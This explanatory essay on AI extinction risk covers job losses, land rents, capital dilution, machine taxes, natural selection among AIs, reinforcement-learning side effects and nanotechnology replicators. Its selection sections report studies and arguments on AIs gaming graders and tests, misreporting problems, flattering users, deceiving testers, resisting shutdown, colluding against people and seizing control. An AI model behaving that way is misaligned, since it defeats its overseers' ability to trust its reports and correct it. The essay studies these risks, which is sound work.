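### What has happened to jobs so far

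AI may be replacing some office workers in the United States, but the signs are faint and have other possible causes. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the country has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

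The researchers attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly moved across the broader economy. But the researchers warn that heavy hiring during the pandemic and the higher interest rates that followed may both account for part of the shortfall.

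Official figures also show job losses in occupations exposed to AI. Business Standard's *US starting to witness heavy job losses in occupations exposed to AI* covers 18 occupations, with about 10 million jobs, that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects AI to affect. Employment in them fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%. Without medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing with the healthcare industry, employment fell by 1.6%, its second yearly fall in a row. Customer service lost about 130,000 jobs, or 4.8%. The list also includes radio presenters, whose numbers have dropped by a fifth since 2022, though streaming was hurting radio long before chatbots arrived.

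Forecasts for the next few years don't have wages falling anywhere near subsistence. In the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) think the American economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. About 11 million workers may have to change occupation, though, and only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by Anthropic, includes an extreme case in which output is 32% higher by 2030. Even in that case, pay in cognitive jobs ends up only 11.5% below where it would have been without AI, and pay in other jobs grows faster than it otherwise would.

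Partial automation can raise the average wage, which is labour's share of output multiplied by output per worker. If automation cuts the share from 60% to 50% but lifts output per worker from $100,000 to $150,000, the average wage rises from $60,000 to $75,000. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that labour's share in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries is still above the level at which wages would be highest. They also estimate that the fall in labour's share accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. Below that level, however, further falls reduce wages. Neither the 1.5 million missing office jobs nor good pay in the 2030s would therefore settle whether Moravec is right.

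### One person's field

The world has roughly 1.6 billion hectares of cropland for 8.2 billion people, or about 0.2 hectares each, a square 45 metres on a side. At average yields, a plot that size grows about 0.7 tonnes of wheat a year, which sells for around $150 and contains enough calories for nearly three people.

The same plot, covered with solar panels in a sunny place, produces about 200 megawatt-hours of electricity a year, worth $7,000 at $35 per megawatt-hour. Most of that money pays for the panels, so rents are a fairer comparison. An American farmer pays about $80 a year to rent 0.2 hectares of cropland, while a solar developer may pay $250 to $1,000. The gap is wider in energy terms. A year's food for one person contains about one megawatt-hour, so the plot could power 200 machines that each used as much energy as a human body. If each machine could do a person's work, a landlord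 could prefer 200 of them to three people without disliking people.

Solar developers can already outbid farmers, yet nearly all the farmland is still there, mainly because the world doesn't need that much electricity. Panels on about 2% of the world's cropland could generate all the electricity people now use, and many of those panels could go in deserts or on rooftops instead. Demand would have to grow about 50-fold before panels needed as much land as all the world's cropland. That would take over 130 years at 3% annual growth, but only 41 at 10%. Moravec's squeeze therefore requires a machine economy far bigger than today's. It also requires that the better sites be used up, or that building on fields be cheaper than building in deserts.

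People might also learn to live off less land. If factories could turn electricity into food with 5% efficiency, a person's food would take 20 megawatt-hours a year, which a tenth of the plot could supply. The American worker who could rent only 0.15 hectares would then have more than enough. But people would still need some land, and machines that kept multiplying could eventually bid up the price of that smaller plot as well.

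### Living on property

The economist Robin Hanson responds that people can thrive alongside superior machines by owning a lot of resources, as long as property rights stop AIs from taking them by force. This summary of his view comes from *Biological humans and the rising tide of AI*, an online post that disagrees with it. Someone with $200,000 in shares that return 5% a year has $10,000 to live on even if wages are zero, and returns might be much higher in an economy that machines were expanding quickly. Barnett is pessimistic about pay but agrees that people can live on what they own. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people vastly better off, because wages are only one source of income.

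Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, replies with the history of the landed aristocracy. When the Industrial Revolution began, aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled the government, so they were well placed to own the factories too. Within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players, often without any violence. Millidge thinks human shareholders in a machine economy would lose ground for similar reasons. The best returns would come from new kinds of property, much of it in young firms that ordinary investors cannot buy into. Owners who did not understand what AI agents were doing could not charge the agents the full value of the capital they used, so the agents would keep some of the gains and reinvest them. The AIs managing a company would also know far more about it than its shareholders did.

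If newcomers take 1% of the original owners' share of wealth in each round of growth, that share falls by about half after 69 rounds. Millidge suspects that established owners in real economies keep less than half of each round's gains. If their share of all wealth halved each round, they would have about 0.1% of it left after ten rounds.

But the owners may still be getting richer. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while newcomers take half of it. The original owners' share has halved, but their wealth has grown fivefold, so they can buy more of anything that factories can make more of. Millidge agrees, and expects people to live better than they do now for decades or even centuries. The aristocrats' descendants did not starve either. A shrinking share is dangerous mainly when people have to bid for something in fixed supply, such as land, because then what they can buy depends on how much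 the other bidders have.

The obvious defence is to own land. A family that keeps its 0.2 hectares can feed itself whatever happens to land prices, and rising prices make it richer. Land is still cheap in places. The price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres (160 hectares) of pasture in Montana, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after full automation. The danger is that the family eventually sells its plot for a fortune and the grandchildren spend the money. A law against selling the last plot would prevent this, but it would restrict what people may do with their own property.

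The dilution argument also assumes that AIs can own property, or control it so completely that the legal owner hardly matters. If they can't, the newcomers who take the gains are other people, and humanity as a whole still owns everything. Millidge himself sees little economic reason to build fully independent AIs and wants governments to prevent them.

*Biological humans and the rising tide of AI* objects that property rights give way when somebody stands to gain enough by breaking them. Farmers took land from nomads by force, and English landowners took shared land from commoners through enclosure, which turned it into private fields. Hanson answers that if AIs robbed people, they would have to fear that other AIs would rob them. The post replies that AIs would gain less from robbing each other, so they could agree to rob only humans.

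Enclosure is the better of the two examples, because much of it was legal. Landowners dominated the Parliament that passed the enclosure acts, and commoners lost grazing and firewood that their families had relied on for generations. But England's population roughly tripled between 1750 and 1850, partly because farms and factories could use the labour of people who had lost their land. Enclosure therefore shows that a legal system can strip weak owners of their property, but people who lost their land to a machine economy may not survive as the commoners did, because they would have no such work to go to.

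*Capital in the 22nd Century* reports that about 25% of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% hold no shares. The poorer half keep about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and a modest house in Kansas City would contribute nothing to an AI boom. Poor countries would lose their best way of catching up. They now grow quickly by putting plentiful labour to better use, which stops working once machines can replace that labour, a point the essay credits to the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz.

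According to the essay, wealth would become steadily more concentrated after full automation, because rich people save more and earn higher returns. Their saving now raises other people's wages by funding equipment that makes workers more productive, but full automation would end that effect. Without redistribution, almost everything would end up belonging to the heirs of those who were richest at the start and kept saving. Billions of people could die as a result, but high prices could drive humanity extinct only if the heirs also lost their property, through sale, dilution, law or force.

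### Taxing the machines

Moravec's taxes would protect people who own nothing, but governments would have to raise them in a new way. Most now rely heavily on taxing work. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, borrow a formula from Korinek and another economist, Lee Lockwood, for the most that taxes on labour can raise as a share of national output:

maximum = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

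Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how far the taxable labour base shrinks as taxes rise. If ε is 1, labour taxes can raise at most 37.5% of output when α is 40%, about 9% when α is 90%, and about 1% when α is 99%.

Korinek and Lockwood divide the future into two stages. In the first, people are still the main consumers, and a government can tax what they buy. Irwin, Wu and Barez propose a tax on tokens, the small chunks of text that AI companies charge for. The money would go to the customer's country, so countries without data centres would get a share. In the second stage, machines do most of the consuming as well as the producing, and a government has to decide how much of the machines' own capital to take. *Capital in the 22nd Century* argues for a steeply progressive tax on capital, which would have to be worldwide because capital can move to wherever taxes are lowest.

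Land can't move, which makes it easier to tax. In the 1,000-fold example, all the rent on Earth comes to 10% of output, so a government could lease every field back for its people by taxing at most 10% of output. It could instead reserve the fields for people. Cropland is about 12% of the world's land outside Antarctica, and if it is no more useful to machines than other land, reserving it would reduce output by only about 1.3%.

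A government that answered to its people could easily afford that, but somebody still has to want to pay. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an online essay, warns that AI which replaces labour gives society less reason to care about people, which is also the worry behind gradual disempowerment. Irwin, Wu and Barez therefore want the taxes in place before governments stop depending on workers. A state that no longer needed its citizens could gain 1.3% by letting the machines have the farms, and it might feel unable to refuse if its rivals had already done so.

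## Does natural selection favour machines over people?

A state that keeps its farms when machines could use the land gives up a little growth every year, and so does a company that waits for human managers to approve its decisions. The loss may be too small for anyone to notice. But if states, companies and AIs compete for centuries, those that gave up the least growth could end up with nearly everything, even if their founders were all fond of people.

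This argument treats AIs as an evolving population. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin stated three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Genes are only one way to meet these conditions. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AIs will meet all three.

He argues that AIs will vary because armies, companies and private users need different things from them, and because a varied group of systems usually makes better decisions than any single one. He also expects owners to set different rules. For example, one company might tell its AI not to break the law, while a less scrupulous one might tell its AI only to avoid getting caught.

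Later AIs will resemble earlier ones because developers copy and modify models that work. Even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse old designs and data. Hendrycks compares this with web browsers, which have no offspring but still evolve. Google's Chrome spread because people liked its features, and Microsoft eventually dropped Internet Explorer for a browser built on the same technology as Chrome.

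Some AIs will also spread faster than others. Being useful helps an AI spread, as does only seeming useful or being hard to switch off. A company is more likely to keep an AI that its daily operations depend on than one that is easy to remove, even if nobody designed the first to be hard to remove.

AIs already meet these conditions to some degree, but so do manufactured products such as kettles, because manufacturers copy the designs that sell, so meeting the conditions proves little. Hendrycks accepts that the open question is how strong the selection will be. He expects it to be strong if AIs vary widely, compete fiercely and change quickly. An AI that rewrites its own code might go through many versions in an hour, whereas a human generation takes decades.

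### Selfishness without malice

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish. He calls an AI selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not it is aware of anything. His examples include male lions, which kill cubs fathered by rivals so that the mothers will mate again. These killings account for about a quarter of cub deaths. A gene for sparing every cub would die out because its carriers would leave fewer cubs.

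This definition is broad. Hendrycks says an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often selfish in this sense. Such AIs already exist, and their owners can delete many of them whenever they like. The dangerous AIs would be those that deceive people, resist shutdown and gather power, and selection could favour AIs that take people's jobs without favouring these.

Hendrycks argues that an AI with looser rules has more options. An AI that breaks the law only when it can get away with it can do everything a law-abiding AI can, and sometimes more. This is an advantage where cheating goes unpunished, but a reputation for honesty may be worth more where courts and customers reliably catch cheats, since few people would give their bank password to an AI known to steal.

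Evolution also produces cooperation, as when vampire bats feed blood to hungry members of their group. Hendrycks replies that the usual causes of cooperation would make AIs help one another rather than people. Animals return favours when they expect to need more favours later, but people may have little to offer a far more capable AI. Animals also help their relatives, but AIs and people aren't related. A group of AIs that has to support people would tend to lose to a group that doesn't.

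A very intelligent AI might instead come to behave decently through reasoning. Hendrycks points out that this would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for people, and the AI acts on them. An AI that aimed for as much happiness as possible might decide that digital minds would produce more of it than people in the same space.

His forecast is that people become a displaced, second-class species. That is disempowerment, and the argument needs a further step to reach extinction.

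### How quickly a small advantage adds up

Suppose there are two kinds of AI. Careful ones set aside some resources for people, and careless ones reinvest everything and so grow slightly faster. If both grow steadily, the time until the careless ones hold 99% of all resources is:

years = ln(99 / starting ratio) / difference in yearly growth rates

The starting ratio is the careless AIs' resources divided by the careful ones', and ln is the natural logarithm. If the careless AIs start with 1% of the resources, the ratio is 1/99. With an advantage of one percentage point, the formula gives 9.19 / 0.01, or 919 years.

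| Careless AIs' growth advantage | Years from 1% to 99% | Years from 50% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 919 | 460 |
| 5 percentage points | 184 | 92 |
| 20 percentage points | 46 | 23 |

Like Millidge's human shareholders, the careful AIs could keep getting richer while their share shrank, but only while total resources kept growing. If total resources were fixed, people started with 99% of them, and the population shrank in proportion to its share, a growth disadvantage of one percentage point a year would reduce the population from 8.2 billion to one person in about 2,700 years. With a disadvantage of 20 points, it would take about 140 years.

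A lot depends on how much being careful slows growth. In the earlier estimate, reserving all the world's cropland for people would reduce output by about 1.3%. If that slowed growth from 10% a year to 9.87%, careless rivals who started with half of everything would need about 3,500 years to reach 99%, which leaves plenty of time for somebody to change the rules. Keeping people in charge could slow growth far more than keeping them fed, because it slows every decision. Selection would therefore be much stronger against human control than against human survival. But once the people in control were the only ones insisting on reserving the cropland, selection against their control would threaten human survival too.

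### Successors that thrive without what people value

In his 2004 paper *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom considers how selection would affect the successors themselves. He imagines uploads competing for work. An upload could save money by buying arithmetic from a specialised program, then memory, then planning, and each replacement would make it more competitive. If consciousness depends on how the parts of a human mind fit together, at some point no one would be conscious any more, although economic activity would continue.

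In Bostrom's other scenario, the uploads stay conscious but have no fun. Employers make millions of copies of the most productive workers, and copies that spend time on music, jokes or friendship lose their jobs to copies that don't. Bostrom suggests people may have evolved some of these pleasures as displays, because it is hard to be funny or dance well without a healthy brain and body. Uploads that could inspect one another's records would not need such displays.

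The spread of farming is a mild precedent, because it shows that a way of life can take over without being better for those who live it. In many places early farmers were shorter and sicker than the foragers before them, but farming spread because it fed more people per hectare.

Still, Bostrom offers these scenarios as possibilities, and both rest on guesses about what is efficient. Nobody knows what consciousness does or how many resources it uses. If it is the most efficient way to do some kinds of thinking, selection will preserve it. Selection will also preserve play if playful minds invent more. The scenarios also give little detail about how the last biological humans die, because uploads have already taken over the economy by the time selection starts to remove consciousness and play. But they show why leaving the future to competition could be a disaster even for someone who would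 be happy to see uploads replace people.

Bostrom's solution is a "singleton", a single highest authority that can settle any global coordination problem. It might be a world government, a dominant AI or a set of rules that everyone enforces. A singleton could tax some kinds of successor and subsidise others so that conscious, playful minds prospered. Bostrom thinks nothing weaker would control evolution in the long run, because groups that did not restrain themselves would outcompete any that did.

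### Machines and bodies need different conditions

The philosopher Forrest Landry and the AI safety organiser Remmelt Ellen apply selection to hardware. They call their argument substrate-needs convergence, the substrate being the physical stuff that a system is made of. It runs as follows:

1. Machine parts wear out, so machines that survive without people must also run the mines, chemical plants and factories that make new parts.
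2. Making and running hardware requires different conditions from those that living bodies need. Chemical reactions keep a body alive at around room temperature, while chips are made of stable materials that take extreme heat to reshape.
3. Parts have many side effects on their surroundings. Parts whose side effects happen to help make more such parts become more common.
4. No control system can detect and correct all these effects.
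5. The environment therefore drifts towards what machines need and out of the range in which people can live.

This argument does not require an AI to want anything, unlike the more familiar argument that an AI with almost any goal would seek resources and power. Landry and Ellen compare the process to a parasite that infects rats and makes them less afraid of cats. The parasite has no plan, but it spreads because cats eat the infected rats. Landry estimates that self-sufficient machinery would take less than 500 years to wipe out life across whole ecosystems.

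The first two steps are fairly safe, but the second does not show that machines need to change the outdoors. A steelworks keeps its furnace at over 1,500°C while people eat lunch in the canteen next door. If machines can likewise create the conditions they need inside buildings, the outdoors can stay suitable for people.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, which Landry and Ellen have not shown in the form they need. Surely nobody can predict every effect of a worldwide industry, but people could survive without such predictions as long as somebody kept a fairly short list of things within limits, such as temperature, oxygen, clean water and the main poisons. Nobody has to predict who will open a window for a thermostat to keep a house warm. Landry and Ellen answer that controls select for whatever they fail to detect. That is a serious worry about slow poisons that nobody measures,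 but an effect large enough to kill everyone would be hard to miss for centuries. It is easier to imagine machines detecting such an effect and having no reason to prevent it.

### People as breeders

Dogs outnumber wolves by more than a thousand to one because people feed dogs and breed the ones they like. People also decide which AIs to copy, so we might expect selection to produce AIs that suit people.

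This works only while people do the choosing. Once AIs train, buy and manage other AIs, the breeders are machines too. Even now, human breeders do not always get what they select for. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone. Within a few generations they also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. (The first foxes came from fur farms, so some of these traits may be older than the experiment.)

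Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, looked for the same effect in AI. They used the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait spreads:

change in average trait = Cov(w, s) + E(w · Δs)

Here s is how much of the trait an individual has, and w is how many copies it leaves compared with the average. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The last term is an average of changes in the trait during copying, and it is zero if copies are exact. Suppose half of 100 AIs flatter their users. If flatterers leave 1.2 copies each and the others 0.8, the covariance is 0.1, and the share of flatterers rises from 50% to 60% in one round. If every AI flattered its users equally, the covariance would be zero and selection could not change the amount of flattery.

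In reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good answers, a model's possible answers correspond to the population in natural selection. Training makes rewarded answers more likely, along with anything else those answers have in common. Soubki and colleagues trained versions of a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded them only for correct answers. Most versions also saw a hint from another person, which was correct between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the version. The researchers then tested the models with wrong hints. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint, while those whose hints had been right a quarter of the time or less followed almost none.

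Nobody had rewarded the models for agreeing with people, but during training, agreeing was often a quick way to get the right answer. With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a random guess, so the models gained nothing by following it. The Price equation closely matched the measured changes, which is unsurprising because it is a method of accounting that holds for any change. Soubki and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot forecast a training run.

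Larger models also pick up unintended habits. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a game-playing AI that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the AI learned to run right. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of one training run and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions sided more with the grader. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current AIs routinely play down problems or write code that fits only the test cases to score well.

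More varied training may make this worse, because working out what the grader will score highly earns rewards in every kind of task, while a trick specific to one kind earns them only there. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if the training is varied enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper makes a similar prediction for training with a fixed amount of computing.

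Some evidence also supports the breeders, since good traits, like bad ones, can spread further than expected. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI added a small amount of training that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that the model improved on 44 of 53 tests of behaviours such as deception and flattery. Training on health questions alone also made it less likely to cheat for rewards in other areas.

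Bad traits that an AI learns in one setting do not always spread to others. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on the most badly designed tasks they could find. The model cheated eagerly on graded work, but it still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, unless the researchers made it clear that a grader was scoring its answer. That exception is worrying, but it falls far short of general hostility to people.

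Developers can test for bad traits and train them away, but testing is also a form of selection. If ten of 100 candidate models are harmful and a test catches eight of them, discarding those eight is well worth doing, because it reduces the harmful share from 10% to about 2%. Repeating the test won't catch the other two, because they can pass it. Hendrycks compares such models to the Volkswagen cars that ran cleanly only during emissions tests.

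This evidence suggests that people who select AIs get traits they did not ask for. Hendrycks's argument also depends on those traits becoming harmful to people faster than developers can correct them. The training experiments cannot show whether this will happen, because in each of them people still chose the rewards and could start again if they disliked the result.

### Exact copies and a single ruler

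Natural selection needs variation. Mutations supply it in animals, but software can prevent almost all of it by checking its copies. Suppose each stored bit has a one in 10¹⁵ chance of flipping between generations, and an AI keeps three separate copies and uses the majority value for each bit. The chance of an error in a given bit then falls to about three in 10³⁰ per generation. A billion-bit description of the AI's goals could pass through a billion generations with about a three in a trillion chance of any error.

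Perfect copying is a good answer to the fear that an AI's goals will slowly decay through copying errors. It is a much weaker answer to Hendrycks, because he expects most variation to come from different people building AIs for different purposes. If ten companies copy their AIs perfectly, ten kinds of AI still compete. Perfect copying may even help selection, because a winning design never loses its advantage through copying errors. Landry and Ellen would add that identical code can have different effects as the machinery around it changes.

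A careful AI might also keep up with a careless rival by being patient. If it cares about people's long-term future, it can invest as much as the rival now and use the returns to help people later. Selection would then favour the rival only because the careful AI uses some resources to keep some people alive in the meantime.

A single dominant power, such as Bostrom's singleton, could end the competition. Hendrycks prefers an alliance of AIs and people strong enough to restrain any single AI that tries to seize control. He admits that the alliance would fail if one AI were stronger than all the others combined, and that its AI members might collude against people. States might agree to limit the competition before that happened. But if an AI became the sole ruler, people's survival would depend on that AI's goals much more than on selection.

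### Do fitter newcomers always remove the old species?

Bacteria are still everywhere, some two billion years after more complex cells appeared. About 2,000 foreign plant species now grow wild in New Zealand, roughly as many as the native ones, but only a handful of native plants have died out. The country's birds have done much worse. More than 50 species have disappeared since people arrived, mostly because people hunted them, cleared their forests or brought in rats and stoats.

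Ecologists expect one species to drive out another when both depend on exactly the same limited resource, and the two to coexist when their needs differ enough. Neanderthals hunted much the same animals as modern humans and vanished within several thousand years of modern humans spreading across Europe, although a changing climate and small, inbred groups may have contributed. Machines don't eat, which gives people some hope of living alongside them as bacteria live alongside people. But stoats wiped out birds without competing with them for food, and machines could wipe out people by taking their farmland. How much land and living matter machines would take depends largely on what they are made of and how they are built.

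## What does nanotechnology add to the danger?

A steel robot has little use for a forest except as a building site, but a machine built mainly from carbon could use the trees as well. Living things are about 23% carbon by weight, while the rocks of the Earth's crust contain only about 0.03%, and wood also stores energy. The nanotechnology researcher Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, compares living matter to an ore that such machines might mine for both carbon and energy. ("Ecophagy" means eating the environment.)

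Many designs for molecular nanotechnology rely on diamond-like carbon. The technology might let machines copy themselves from simple chemicals, without the long chain of specialised suppliers needed to make a modern computer chip.

### From one machine to 69 billion

Drexler's 1986 proposal, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes at length, centres on a machine he called an assembler. It would be smaller than a living cell and have a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long. A tape of bumpy molecules would hold its instructions, as punched paper tape once did for computers. Conveyors would bring groups of atoms to the arm, which would press each group into the position given on the tape, where a chemical reaction would bond it.

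An assembler's arm would be about 50 million times shorter than a human arm, and shorter arms can move faster, so Drexler considered a million movements a second sluggish. A self-copying device with several arms, a tape reader and a small computer would need fewer than 150 million atoms, but Drexler assumed a billion to leave a margin. If it placed a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is roughly how long a bacterium takes in good conditions.

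Suppose somebody puts one of these machines in a vat of suitable chemicals. There are two machines after 1,000 seconds, four after 2,000 and eight after 3,000:

number of machines = 2^(time ÷ copying time)

After ten hours, or 36,000 seconds, the machines have doubled 36 times, so the vat holds 2³⁶ of them, or about 69 billion. Together they weigh about a milligram. Roughly eight hours later they weigh a ton, and if nothing stopped them, they would outweigh the Earth less than 39 hours after the start.

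In practice, the chemicals would run out long before that. Outside the vat, the machines would have to find every element they needed, in the right proportions. Sulphur makes up about 4% to 8% of the designs Freitas examined but only 0.2% of a human body, and he estimates that collecting enough of it could make copying up to 41 times slower. At the slowest rate, the first machine would not have finished its first copy after ten hours. A better design might use less sulphur, though.

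Energy and heat set further limits. Freitas uses Drexler's estimate that making a kilogram of this machinery would give off about 100 megajoules of heat, five times the energy in a kilogram of wood. A square metre of ground receives at most 10 megajoules of visible sunlight in eight hours, so a perfectly efficient solar-powered machine covering that area would need ten such days to make one kilogram. In the vat, making the last half-ton in 1,000 seconds would release heat as fast as 25,000 two-kilowatt electric heaters, and the chemicals would boil.

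Copying errors also add up. The US National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of federal nanotechnology research, explains that a product with more parts is more likely to contain a mistake. If an assembler misplaced one atom in a million, each billion-atom copy would contain about a thousand misplaced atoms. Some of these errors might be harmless, and factories can test parts and discard bad ones, but even a good copy could eventually wear out or be damaged.

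### Grey goo, weapons and cheap factories

Nanotechnology might contribute to extinction through runaway replicators, through weapons, or through cheap factories that let AI do without human workers. The factories fit the side-effect argument best, because people would build them to get cheap goods, energy and medicine.

Weapons fit the argument less well. The ordinary desire for security could drive an arms race in nanotechnology, but the victims of an attack die because somebody chose to attack them. If a weapon spread out of control and killed everyone else too, those further deaths would be a side effect of war rather than commerce.

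The runaway replicators, tiny machines that turn the living world into copies of themselves, are usually called "grey goo". Drexler warned in 1986 that tough artificial "bacteria" could outcompete real ones and reduce the biosphere to dust within days, and that humanity had to avoid certain kinds of accident with replicating assemblers.

Drexler later came to think that useful factories would not need free-living replicators. *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), which he wrote with Chris Phoenix, describes nanofactories whose tiny machines stay fixed in place and work on chemicals that people supply. Such a factory could make the parts for another factory, but it could not move about, feed on natural materials or evolve. Phoenix and Drexler argue that a free-living replicator would be very hard to build and offer little reward, and that governments should ban it. They worry more about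 other nanotechnology weapons, which would be easier to make and attract more money. Freitas, too, thinks it highly unlikely that anyone would create an all-consuming replicator purely by accident.

This makes a laboratory accident much less plausible, but somebody might still build a free-living machine for an ordinary reason. Purified chemicals cost money, and a machine that ran on sunlight and dead leaves would be cheaper. In 1935, scientists released cane toads in Queensland to protect sugar cane from beetles. The toads did little to control the beetles, and their descendants have spread across northern Australia. A ban on free-living replicators would have to hold even when a proposed machine seemed useful.

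### Fast replicators would be hot

Freitas calculated how quickly replicators could consume the living world if somebody released them. He estimated the total mass of living things at about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms and supposed that the smallest workable replicator might copy itself in 100 seconds. If copying speed were the only limit, one such machine and its copies could convert the whole biosphere in about two hours. Spreading on the wind from a single place would take about a month, but Freitas does not rely on this limit because replicators could start from many places.

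Heat is a stricter limit. The Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it warms. Freitas therefore works out the shortest time in which replicators could complete their final doubling without pushing the planet above a given temperature:

time = E ÷ (2.8 × 10⁷ × T⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷)

Here E is the heat from the final doubling in joules, which Freitas puts at about 5 × 10²³, and T is the Earth's average temperature in kelvin. The first term in the brackets is the heat the Earth radiates each second, and the second is the heat it receives from the Sun. In this simplified model the two balance at 281 K, or 8°C. If the planet warms by 4°C, it radiates about 10¹⁶ watts more than it receives, which is about 500 times the rate at which humanity now uses energy. Dividing E by 10¹⁶ watts gives 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 19 months, which Freitas rounds to 20.

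| Warming | Shortest time for the final doubling |
|---|---|
| 4°C | about 20 months |
| 19°C | about 4 months |
| 39°C | about 6 to 7 weeks |
| 92°C (water boils) | about 12 days |

Replicators fast enough to finish within weeks would therefore heat the planet so much that nobody could miss them. Slower ones might escape notice by heat-measuring satellites, but people could still find them by testing soil and water. Plants would also have time to regrow. Freitas estimates that replicators would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of the world's living matter each year to outpace the regrowth.

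The times in the table assume 100 megajoules per kilogram. Drexler thinks 0.1 megajoules may be possible in theory, which would cut each time by a factor of a thousand. But nobody has a design anywhere near that efficient. After billions of years of evolution, living things still use about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they take in, so Freitas doubts that early nanotechnology would do much better.

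Freitas considers 20 months plenty of time to mount a defence. That may be too optimistic, because people would starve once their crops failed, long before the last forest disappeared. His proposed defences also include worldwide patrols of tiny machines that inspect living cells. In *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, a message to an email list, Yudkowsky (2000) endorses the programmer Hal Finney's objection that the replicators could be crude, so they might arrive many years before the patrols, which would be among the most advanced uses of nanotechnology imaginable. Bradbury (2000), in a reply on the same list, answers that existing sensors could detect very small hot spots. He may be right, but somebody would still need a way to destroy the replicators once they were found.

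### Factories that need no workers

Designing nanofactories so that they could not escape would remove much of the danger of grey goo but none of the danger of cheap manufacturing. It might even increase the danger of cheap manufacturing, because people would be more willing to buy them.

People would want nanotechnology for its benefits and fear falling behind rivals if they refused it. Joy recalls Drexler's promises of very cheap solar power, cures for cancer and the common cold, a cleaned-up environment, and almost any product for no more than the cost of wood. In his 2003 exchange with the chemist Richard Smalley, Drexler also argued that making moving parts a million times smaller would let them work a million times faster, so each kilogram of factory would produce far more. He wrote that failing to develop the technology in a competitive world would amount to unilateral disarmament.

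A nanofactory that turned simple chemicals into computers, solar panels, robots and more nanofactories could replace most of the people AI still depends on. It would also leave less time to react. If industry and its use of power grew by 10% a year, the solar panels to supply it would need as much land as all the world's cropland in 41 years. If they doubled every year, it would take less than six years, and if they doubled every month, less than six months. Drexler's doubling time of 1,000 seconds is far shorter than a month.

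But if the same factories could build food from air, water and electricity, they could make people much cheaper to support, even as they made human workers less necessary. Somebody with power would still have to want to pay for that support.

### Joy's case for giving up some research

Joy had admired Drexler's work in the 1980s, but conversations with physicists persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon. In 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronics built from single molecules had become practical. Joy then reread Drexler's warnings and concluded that assemblers would probably be possible within 20 years, but no one built one in that time.

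In his essay, Joy argues that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology differ from earlier dangerous technologies because their products can copy themselves. One replicator can become billions, while a bomb explodes only once. Building a nuclear weapon also takes rare materials and protected information, but Joy feared that even a small group would need only knowledge to cause mass destruction with the new technologies.

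Joy also thought ordinary motives were pushing the work forward. Companies were developing the new technologies openly and for profit, whereas governments had developed nuclear weapons in secret, at first out of fear of Hitler. In his view, people now had no enemy to defeat and were driven by "our habits, our desires, our economic system, and our competitive need to know". He also considered defensive shields too dangerous, because a worldwide immune system of tiny machines might malfunction and attack the biosphere it was supposed to protect.

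Joy therefore proposed "relinquishment", or giving up research that is too dangerous. His model was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons, which was followed by international treaties against biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. Inspectors would have to check commercial laboratories on an unprecedented scale, even though companies would want to protect their secrets. Scientists would need a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and the courage to report colleagues who broke it.

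In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Ralph Merkle reply that relinquishment would make the world more dangerous. They think attempts to block the research would fail and would slow work on defences, because responsible groups would be the most likely to obey. The biological weapons treaty gives this reply some support, since the Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

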